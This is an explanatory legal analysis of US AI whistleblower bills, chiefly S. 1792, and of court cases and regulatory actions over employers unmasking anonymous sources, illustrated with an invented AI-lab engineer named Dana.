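The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI workers throughout the United States a single federal protection from retaliation. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Without it, Dana, who works in San Francisco, has to rely on California's law with its 50-casualty threshold, the securities laws, or a European reporting tool that can't protect her job if she wants to warn about a dangerous model. The bill would help considerably if her company had already punished her, but it would do very little to keep her name secret.

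### What employees could report

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any employer, whatever its revenue and however much computing power it uses. They could report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
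- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

If Dana's lab let 400 people copy the weights of one of its most advanced models, she could report that as a security lapse. She would need only a reasonable belief that she was right.

Under the bill, she could report to a supervisor, a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the problem, a regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member of Congress. The bill would not protect a report to a journalist or to a private evaluator such as METR. It is unclear whether SB 53 protects a report to Congress.

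The bill also leaves out some of the people who test models. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers at outside evaluation organizations often work with a lab through a partnership. Because the lab doesn't pay them, it is not their employer under the bill. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. An employee who reports that her company broke SB 53 would still have to rely on California law, unless the breach also involved a danger of the kind the bill covers.

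### A "substantial and specific" danger

The danger standard comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which has applied it to federal employees for decades. The standard has no minimum number of casualties. In a 2010 case about a police chief who had warned that too few officers were patrolling national parks and parkways, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

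If Dana's tests show that a model could attack a hospital network and kill or seriously injure about 40 patients, the toll is too low for SB 53, but the danger is specific and threatens people she can identify. LawAI describes a model that gives very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Unlike the federal standard, SB 53 has a list of weapons, and it probably doesn't cover this example either because conventional explosives are not on the list.

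A warning that AI might someday escape human control would be harder to bring under the Act. The harm would be extremely serious, but Dana would struggle to say how likely it was or when it might happen.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They say that no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement, and that it lets an employer argue that any response, even a superficial one, was appropriate. If the company answered Dana's hospital test by adding a warning to the user manual, a court might have to decide whether that was enough. They overstate the problem slightly when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, since the bill asks only for a reasonable belief. But the wording could also hurt someone who reports quickly. If Dana calls a regulator on the afternoon she gets her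 results, the company has not yet had time to respond, and it can argue that it had not failed to do so.

### No protection for her name

S. 1792 does not create an anonymous reporting channel in the government or inside companies. It does not require the agencies that receive reports to keep names confidential, and it has no penalty for an official who reveals a name or a manager who tries to discover it. Some agencies, such as the SEC, have their own confidentiality duties, but an employee would have to find out which rules applied before choosing where to report.

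The bill does not require Dana to sign her report. She could send an unsigned letter to a regulator and still claim protection later, but proving that her managers connected the letter to her would be as hard as it is under California law. The bill bans retaliation for an act "done by the covered individual", so it does not clearly protect Omar, the colleague whom the company wrongly suspected. It also forbids blacklisting and harassment, which might help Dana if her employer passed her name to other labs.

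### From the Labor Department to court

Suppose Dana reports anonymously, and the company guesses that it was her and dismisses her. She can't go straight to court. The bill borrows its procedure from a law that protects airline workers:

1. Dana files a complaint with the Labor Department. The airline law gives her 90 days from the dismissal.
2. The department notifies everyone she has named in the complaint, including her employer. The company now knows for certain who made the report.
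3. The department investigates. Dana and the company have to prove the same things, in the same order, as under SB 53.
4. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe her, it can order the company to take her back while the case continues.
5. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

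The public may learn her name at a Labor Department hearing, and ordinarily will when she sues. The bill would help her a little by creating a federal claim, which would let her sue in federal court even if she and the company were both in California. The judge would then apply the garment workers' test to her request for a pseudonym, instead of the stricter test from *Roe v. Smith*.

The bill gives whistleblowers years to sue, but that is little help to someone who missed the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Department of Labor.

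If Dana wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her lawyers' fees. Double pay may only replace what she lost if much of her pay was equity. According to Gitau and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, and courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as lost pay. If an engineer earns that median, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year, a court that excludes the equity would award her twice $278,500, or $557,000, which is what she would have earned. A court that includes it would award her about $1.1 million.

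No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require arbitration first, as OpenAI's agreement now does for many claims. An employer also could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against someone who made a protected report. But Gitau and colleagues note that the bill would not stop a company from putting such a clause in its contracts, and an employee who does not know it is unenforceable may obey it.

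### The other federal proposals

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill with protections that Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical. Congress considers that bill must-pass, so the amendment had a better chance of reaching a vote than a standalone bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

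The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect reports to the same recipients and would likewise send complaints to the Labor Department first. Its list of protected reports does not separately mention security lapses, but it includes whatever federal employees may disclose under the Whistleblower Protection Act. It therefore covers reports of substantial and specific dangers regardless of how the employer responded. A court would have to decide how rules for government employees apply to a private company.

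According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would turn leading state laws on retaliation against whistleblowers into national standards. It would also restrict state AI laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower protections in it. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

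General laws would stay in force, so section 1102.5 should still protect California employees. It is less clear what would happen to SB 53's anonymous channel, because the summary does not list internal reporting among the subjects states could not regulate. If SB 53's transparency rules no longer applied, employees could not report violations of them, so section 1102.5 would protect fewer warnings about AI.

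None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on the Senate bill since its referral to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025. Only one of the committee's 23 members has co-sponsored the bill, although 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to the Office of Chuck Grassley.

The defense bill has gone furthest. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The whistleblower amendment can become law only if both chambers agree to include it in the final text.

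The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no step after the bill went to two House committees on July 23. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

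New rules could also come from the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the government. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due in January 2027 and could include a channel for staff to report concerns. But an employee probably could not sue a company for breaking a voluntary commitment, just as Dana probably could not enforce the EU's Code of Practice.

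### Proposals for closing the gaps

LawAI recommends that any federal law set up a formal way to report AI risks, such as a hotline or a government office that handles reports securely. Congress did something similar for railroads and trucking when it told agencies to write rules for receiving safety reports. With a formal channel for AI risks, an employee would know where to go, and her report would reach people equipped to deal with it. If the office had an encrypted mailbox like the EU's, it could also question someone who withheld her name.

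LawAI also wants outside testers to be able to report confidentially. Congress could copy the SEC's duty of confidentiality for the new office, but how well it protected people would also depend on the exceptions. If the office could show Dana's report to the company whenever it brought a case, she would be in much the same position as an SEC whistleblower.

Gitau and colleagues propose a long list of amendments to S. 1792, none of which would create an anonymous channel or a duty of confidentiality. Most of them would make retaliation more expensive or easier to prove:

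- The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide yearly revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $50 million, compared with $10,000 in California.
- Managers who deliberately retaliate could go to prison. Federal law already makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about a federal offense, but a dangerous model may involve no offense.
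- If a company punished an employee within 90 days of her report, the law would presume that the report was the reason. The company could try to prove otherwise.
- If an employer withdrew its sponsorship of a whistleblower's visa in retaliation, she could stay and work in the country for up to two years, and longer if her complaint was still pending.
- Companies could not use contracts to discourage protected reports, even if they never enforced them. The SEC has a similar rule.

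The 90-day presumption would help an anonymous reporter less than a named one, because the manager could try to rebut it by saying he didn't know who wrote the report.

Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting people who warn the public, under conditions much like those in the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Disclosures of classified information would remain unprotected.

Rewards are harder to design for AI safety than for fraud, because a company that lawfully releases a dangerous model may owe no penalty for the whistleblower to share. Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts could let an employee who suffers retaliation receive her unvested equity early, which they compare to the SEC's awards. She would receive it only after the retaliation, and she could not claim it anonymously.

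### Objections to a federal law

The bill covers any violation of federal law connected with the use of AI, so a warehouse worker could invoke it after reporting that scheduling software had shortchanged the staff on overtime. Employers can object that so broad a law invites false or trivial claims, but the employee must reasonably believe what she reports, and the bill offers no reward that might tempt her to invent something. An anonymous federal channel would need further checks. Having a lawyer vouch for each reporter, as in the SEC's program, would screen out some impostors but make reporting slower and more expensive.

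The bill limits leaks of trade secrets by protecting reports only to the government and to certain people inside the company. Still, any of the 535 voting members of Congress could receive a detailed account of how a model helps someone build a weapon. LawAI suggests that Congress could protect only reports to a designated office that can store such information safely. An employee who distrusted that office would then have no protection for reporting to anyone else in the government.

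The bill may also protect too little information. It covers only a "lawful act" by the whistleblower, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not extend to warnings about dangers that break no law. If Dana attached confidential test results to such a warning, her employer could argue that she had acted unlawfully and so lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

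Another objection is that officials may not understand the reports they receive. Most regulators and police departments could not judge whether a model's answers about a pathogen would work. LawAI would give the job to whichever agency already had experience with sensitive information about AI security, which in 2025 was a bureau of the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would create a senior Commerce official for AI security to receive companies' incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable 90-day periods after a full one. Dana's report about a nerve agent could lead to a suspension even if the planned release broke no law. But the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no protection from retaliation for her. S. 1792 would protect her, but it would not give any agency the power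 to stop the release.

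## When a company tries to identify an anonymous source

In 2018 two British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, over his attempts to identify who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank. The regulators published a detailed account of his search, and an AI company could search for a source in similar ways. A company can also ask a court to order a website or email provider to name a source, and judges have developed tests for deciding when to grant these requests.

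### The letters to Barclays

In June 2016 a Barclays director received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to represent a long-term shareholder, criticized the bank's hiring of a senior employee, and questioned how Staley had dealt with concerns about the man at a previous employer. Three days later the bank's New York office received a similar letter from people who called themselves Barclays employees.

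According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Staley thought the letters were a malicious campaign by people outside the bank, although he believed some of the older allegations were true. He left the employees' letter alone because the bank's whistleblowing policy might cover it. But on June 28 he asked the security department to find out who John Q. Public was.

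The next day senior colleagues advised him against it, and he stopped. On July 8 the compliance department told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as a whistleblower's report. Without checking, he told the security department on July 11 that he had clearance to resume.

Security staff had the envelope sent to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the sender had bought the postage and how much it cost. The staff then tried to get video of the purchase but failed. On August 3 they told Staley that they could not identify the author.

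The FCA concluded that Staley failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. The letter accused him too, so he had a conflict of interest and should have kept away from the investigation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, reached the same conclusion in its *Final Notice* (2018). The two regulators fined him a total of £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

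In December 2018 New York's financial regulator fined the bank itself $15 million. KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case* describes harsher findings. The head of the whistleblowing team had reminded Staley in July not to look for the anonymous authors. Staley went ahead, and his chief of staff, who had heard the earlier warning, raised no objection. The bank had exempted its directors and most senior managers from whistleblowing training. One influential figure had told staff his or her view of unsigned complaints: "put your name on something, why should we listen to you?"

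These penalties do not rule out every search for an anonymous author. Barclays' own policy allowed one if a report was both false and malicious, and in practice the compliance department made that decision. Staley's mistake was to make it himself when he was one of the people accused. The regulators did not find that he lacked integrity.

The regulators could fine him personally because senior bankers in Britain need their approval and must follow their conduct rules. They also required Barclays to report to them every year, until the end of 2020, any attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers. California's SB 53 imposes no similar duty, so a lab that searched for the author of an internal report would not have to tell the state.

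### Suing an unknown person

If a source has posted on a website, someone outside the company may hold records that identify her. The company can sue her as "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena, an order to hand over those records. She may not yet know about the lawsuit.

A company may need two subpoenas to identify an anonymous source, one to the website where the source posted and one to the source's internet provider. In a 2004 Delaware case, a town councilman named Patrick Cahill sued a commenter on a newspaper's blog who, under the name "Proud Citizen", had written that Cahill was paranoid and showed "obvious mental deterioration". The newspaper gave Cahill the commenter's IP address. It belonged to Comcast, an internet provider, which could match it to a customer.

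A company may sue an anonymous source more to learn the person's name than to win. In *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill* (2005), Chief Justice Steele warned that a plaintiff who loses or drops the lawsuit can still use the name to take revenge. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, American courts generally want to see some evidence for the claim before they allow a subpoena for the speaker's name.

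The best-known test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3*, a 2001 New Jersey decision. According to the Internet Law Treatise's *Dendrite Int'l, Inc. v. Doe No. 3*, a software company sued four people over critical comments on a Yahoo! bulletin board, some of which allegedly gave away trade secrets. The company did not get the name it wanted because it could not show the messages had harmed it. Delaware adopted part of the test in *Doe v. Cahill*, and California developed its own version in *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008) and later decisions.

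| | New Jersey (*Dendrite*) | Delaware (*Cahill*) | California (*Krinsky* and later cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone notify the speaker? | Yes, including on the same message board | Yes, including on the same message board | Yes, but the judge decides who does it |
| What evidence must the plaintiff have? | Some evidence for every part of the claim | Enough to justify a trial, except on facts it cannot know without the name | Some evidence for every part of the claim, as far as it has access to the facts |
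| Does the judge then weigh the speaker's rights against the strength of the case? | Yes | No | No, if the plaintiff needs the name to sue |

Notice gives the speaker a chance to hire a lawyer and object without revealing who she is. The evidence requirement screens out weak claims. Cahill lost because no reasonable person would have taken the blog comments as statements of fact. According to the Digital Media Law Project, Krinsky's claim also failed because the message board posts about her were opinion. California courts have applied the same test to anonymous emails sent to a film producer and an industry executive, so the test is not limited to public posts.

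In New Jersey, the court's final weighing lets a source argue that the company's case is weak and that being identified would end her career. California courts skip this step, so the company gets her name once it has produced its evidence, even if she would suffer badly as a result.

### Anonymous reviews of ZL Technologies

The California Court of Appeal applied the test to employees in *ZL Technologies v. Doe* (2017). Between 2010 and 2012, people describing themselves as current or former staff posted seven anonymous reviews of ZL, an email archiving company, on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate employers. ZL sued them for libel and subpoenaed Glassdoor.

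The trial judge refused to enforce the subpoena, comparing the reviews to writing on bathroom walls. ZL tried and failed to identify the reviewers by other means, and the judge eventually dismissed the case because the company had not delivered the complaint to anyone.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Six of the reviews contained statements that someone could check, such as claims that nearly half the staff left each year or that pay was 30% to 50% below the Silicon Valley standard. The other review complained of "no transparency or accountability", which the court treated as opinion.

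ZL still could not get the names right away. The court held that a company must first produce evidence that the statements are false, even when the speaker would have to prove them true at trial. ZL had offered nothing beyond its own complaint. Twitter and the consumer group Public Citizen had asked the court to add the final weighing step of New Jersey's test, so that reviewers could show that they might be blacklisted in their industry, but the court declined.

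A specific warning is therefore easier to sue over than a vague one, though it is much more useful to the public. Suppose Dana, the invented engineer, posts anonymously that her company's misuse monitoring was down for three weeks. The company can check this statement, so it could be libel if false. But to get her name through a libel claim, the company would need evidence that the monitoring had been working, and if Dana is right, no manager could honestly provide it.

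### Posts that were true but confidential

Telling the truth does not protect a source if the company sues over a broken promise instead. On the day it decided *Dendrite*, the same New Jersey court ruled against an employee of Immunomedics, a drug company. She had posted on Yahoo! as "a worried employee" that the company had run out of diagnostic products in Europe, and later that its chairman was going to fire the European manager. An Immunomedics executive admitted that both statements were true.

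In *Immunomedics, Inc. v. Jean Doe* (2001), Judge Fall nevertheless allowed the company to learn the anonymous poster's identity. The company had evidence that she worked there, that all employees signed a confidentiality agreement, and that her posts broke it. He rejected her argument that she should be able to disprove the claim before losing her anonymity.

This precedent is more worrying for AI employees than the Glassdoor case, because confidentiality agreements are common at AI companies and the most useful posts tend to contain confidential information. But it does not bind courts in California, and Dana could also argue that a danger to the public deserves more weight than a shortage of stock, and that a court should not enforce a contract that would conceal that danger. Her argument would be stronger if she had gone to a regulator, since courts are more willing to excuse a breach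 of confidentiality when the information goes to the government.

How someone sends a message can also weaken her protection. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, a later New Jersey case, people had broken into a hospital's internal network and sent its staff defamatory messages. Judge Fisher held that the trial judge was wrong to protect them by applying the *Dendrite* procedures strictly.

### Apple's search for a leak

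Apple used the same kind of lawsuit to look for the source of a leak after websites published its secret plans for a device to help people record live sound on Apple computers. Apple sued unknown persons and got permission to subpoena the websites' publishers and one publisher's email provider. The trial judge let the subpoenas stand.

In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), the California Court of Appeal blocked Apple's subpoenas to identify online publishers' sources. Justice Rushing's opinion held that the publishers could rely on California's shield law, which protects journalists who refuse to name their sources. LexPlug's *O'Grady v. Superior Court* explains that the publishers also had a First Amendment privilege, which a company can overcome only after exhausting all other sources of the information.

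The email provider could not help Apple either. The federal Stored Communications Act forbids providers to hand over the contents of messages in a civil case unless the subscriber consents, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Subpoenas to Service Providers for Contents of Stored E-Mail*. That ban does not cover a subscriber's name and address, so an anonymous person has to rely on the unmasking tests to protect those.

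The decision protected the publishers and their email, but Apple could still question its own staff. A company that must try every other way of identifying a source before it can subpoena a journalist has more reason to investigate its employees.

### The defense for disclosing trade secrets

A company that identifies an anonymous source may sue her for revealing trade secrets. Her main defense is the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for reporting a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The immunity (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) applies to claims under federal and state trade secret law. It also covers trade secrets in documents she files under seal in a lawsuit.

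An employee who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it stays under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or refer to a policy that does. Otherwise, they cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees under the federal act from an employee they never told about it.

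The immunity applies to trade secret claims and does not mention breach of contract, the claim that exposed the Immunomedics employee. It also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the information. And it may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 an employee of the insurer Unum argued that he had taken documents only to give them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim, because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

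Congress limited the immunity to recipients who can keep a secret and act on a violation. A newspaper would publish the information, where competitors could read it. An outside evaluator such as METR might keep the secret, but it is neither a government body nor a lawyer. An employee does not need the immunity to tell an evaluator anything her company has authorized her to share, but she and the company may later disagree about what it authorized, as the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI suggest.

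### Lawyers, journalists and nonprofits

A source's name is safest with a lawyer. The law protects confidential conversations in which a person seeks legal advice, even if she never hires the lawyer. Courts do not usually extend that protection to a client's name, but they make an exception when the name would reveal what the client confided. In 1960 the Ninth Circuit allowed a lawyer to withhold the names of clients for whom he had anonymously sent the IRS a check for unpaid taxes. A lawyer who files an anonymous tip with the SEC could make a similar argument if the client's employer demanded the client's name.

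None of this applies when an employee talks to the company's own lawyers, because the company can decide to use what she tells them.

Journalists have weaker protection, which varies by court. California's shield law stops judges from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source. Congress has passed no such law for the federal courts, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from naming sources to a grand jury. Many federal judges still protect sources in civil cases, unless the side seeking the name badly needs it and cannot get it elsewhere. A source can sue a newspaper that breaks its promise to keep her name secret, but by then her employer will know who she is.

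A nonprofit that is neither a law firm nor a publisher has no legal privilege to protect its sources. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its plans to restructure. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

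OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. That is a legitimate question in a lawsuit against Musk, and OpenAI did not say it was looking for whistleblowers. But OpenAI would have learned from complete answers which former employees had been talking to these groups.

A nonprofit can ask a judge to cancel or narrow such a subpoena if it is irrelevant or too burdensome. It can also invoke the First Amendment right of association, which the Supreme Court used in 1958 to protect the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights group. A nonprofit that publishes investigations could also cite Apple's case and claim the journalists' shield. Fighting a subpoena costs money, and a group with a handful of staff may find it cheaper to comply. The best protection is to hold no information that could help identify a source. AIWI's Third Opinion service, for example, does not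 ask insiders where they work.

### Forty people, nine people, two people

A company often doesn't need a subpoena to identify a source, because the information is on its own systems. It normally knows who could open a document and who was invited to a meeting, and it can question its staff. Most American employees work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them without showing a good reason, so a manager can act on much less proof than a court would demand.

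Suppose a newspaper reports that Dana's company plans to cut its safety testing from six weeks to two. The article quotes a planning document and describes an argument at a meeting about it. The company assumes that one person is responsible and starts to narrow down the anonymity set:

| What the company knows | People left | Chance for each, if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 40 employees could open the document | 40 | 2.5% |
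| 9 of them attended the meeting | 9 | 11% |
| 2 of those 9, Dana and her colleague Omar, had objected to shorter tests before | 2 | 50% |

Narrowing the list from nine people to two is much less reliable than the table makes it look. Having attended the meeting is good evidence, since the source had to learn about the argument somehow, although an attendee may have described it to someone who wasn't there. Having objected before is only evidence of a motive, and the other seven may have had the same worries and kept quiet.

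Suppose the company thinks Dana and Omar are each five times as likely to be the source as any of the other seven. Giving Dana and Omar a weight of 5 each and the others a weight of 1 each makes a total of 17. Dana and Omar then each have a 5 in 17 chance of being the source, or about 29%. There is a 41% chance that the source is one of the seven who never objected. If the company dismisses both Dana and Omar, it will punish at least one innocent person, and quite possibly two.

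The example also shows that an employee who raises a concern openly before reporting it anonymously will be one of the first people her managers suspect. Companies encourage staff to speak to their managers first, however, and doing so gives her a record that could help her prove retaliation later.

Halliburton, an oil services company, identified a source by this kind of inference. In 2005 Anthony Menendez, who worked on its accounting, confidentially reported the company to the SEC. He later raised the same concerns with the board's audit committee. When the SEC told Halliburton to preserve documents on the subject, the company concluded that he had made the report. An executive emailed Menendez's colleagues and named him as the source, and they began to avoid him.

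### Which laws forbid the search

Most American whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing a source but do not expressly ban them from trying to identify one. These laws include SB 53, the False Claims Act and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not add such a ban.

Securities law goes further, because the SEC has applied Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding reports to the agency, to a company's search for a whistleblower. In 2017 HomeStreet, a bank in Seattle, paid $500,000 to settle charges about its accounting and its treatment of whistleblowers. According to the SEC, the bank had tried to find out who reported it and had suggested to one person it suspected that it might not pay their legal costs. Because HomeStreet settled, no judge decided whether the search alone would have broken the rule.

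A company can also break the law by revealing a source's name. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit held that Halliburton had violated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by retaliating against Menendez when it identified him to his colleagues as the whistleblower. The court upheld a $30,000 award. It did not decide whether a company may try to work out who a source is.

In the European Union, the people who handle a report have a duty of confidentiality, so they generally can't lawfully give a manager the source's name. Member states must also penalize anyone who hinders a report or tries to. The Whistleblower Directive doesn't separately ban comparing access records to identify a source, but European data protection law requires a company to have a legitimate reason for going through them and to collect no more than it needs.

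In New York, the state regulator's later guidance for financial firms lists "anonymity protections" as an element of a good whistleblowing program, according to Mayer Brown's *Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing* (2019). The guidance does not apply to AI companies that the regulator does not supervise.

Even a specific ban would be hard to enforce when a source has gone to more than one recipient. Suppose Dana gave the planning document to both the newspaper and California's Attorney General. Her company can say it is looking only for the newspaper's source, whom SB 53 does not protect, but the same access records will lead to her. If it then dismisses her for the leak to the newspaper, she will have to show that her report to the Attorney General contributed to the decision, though the company may not have known about that report.
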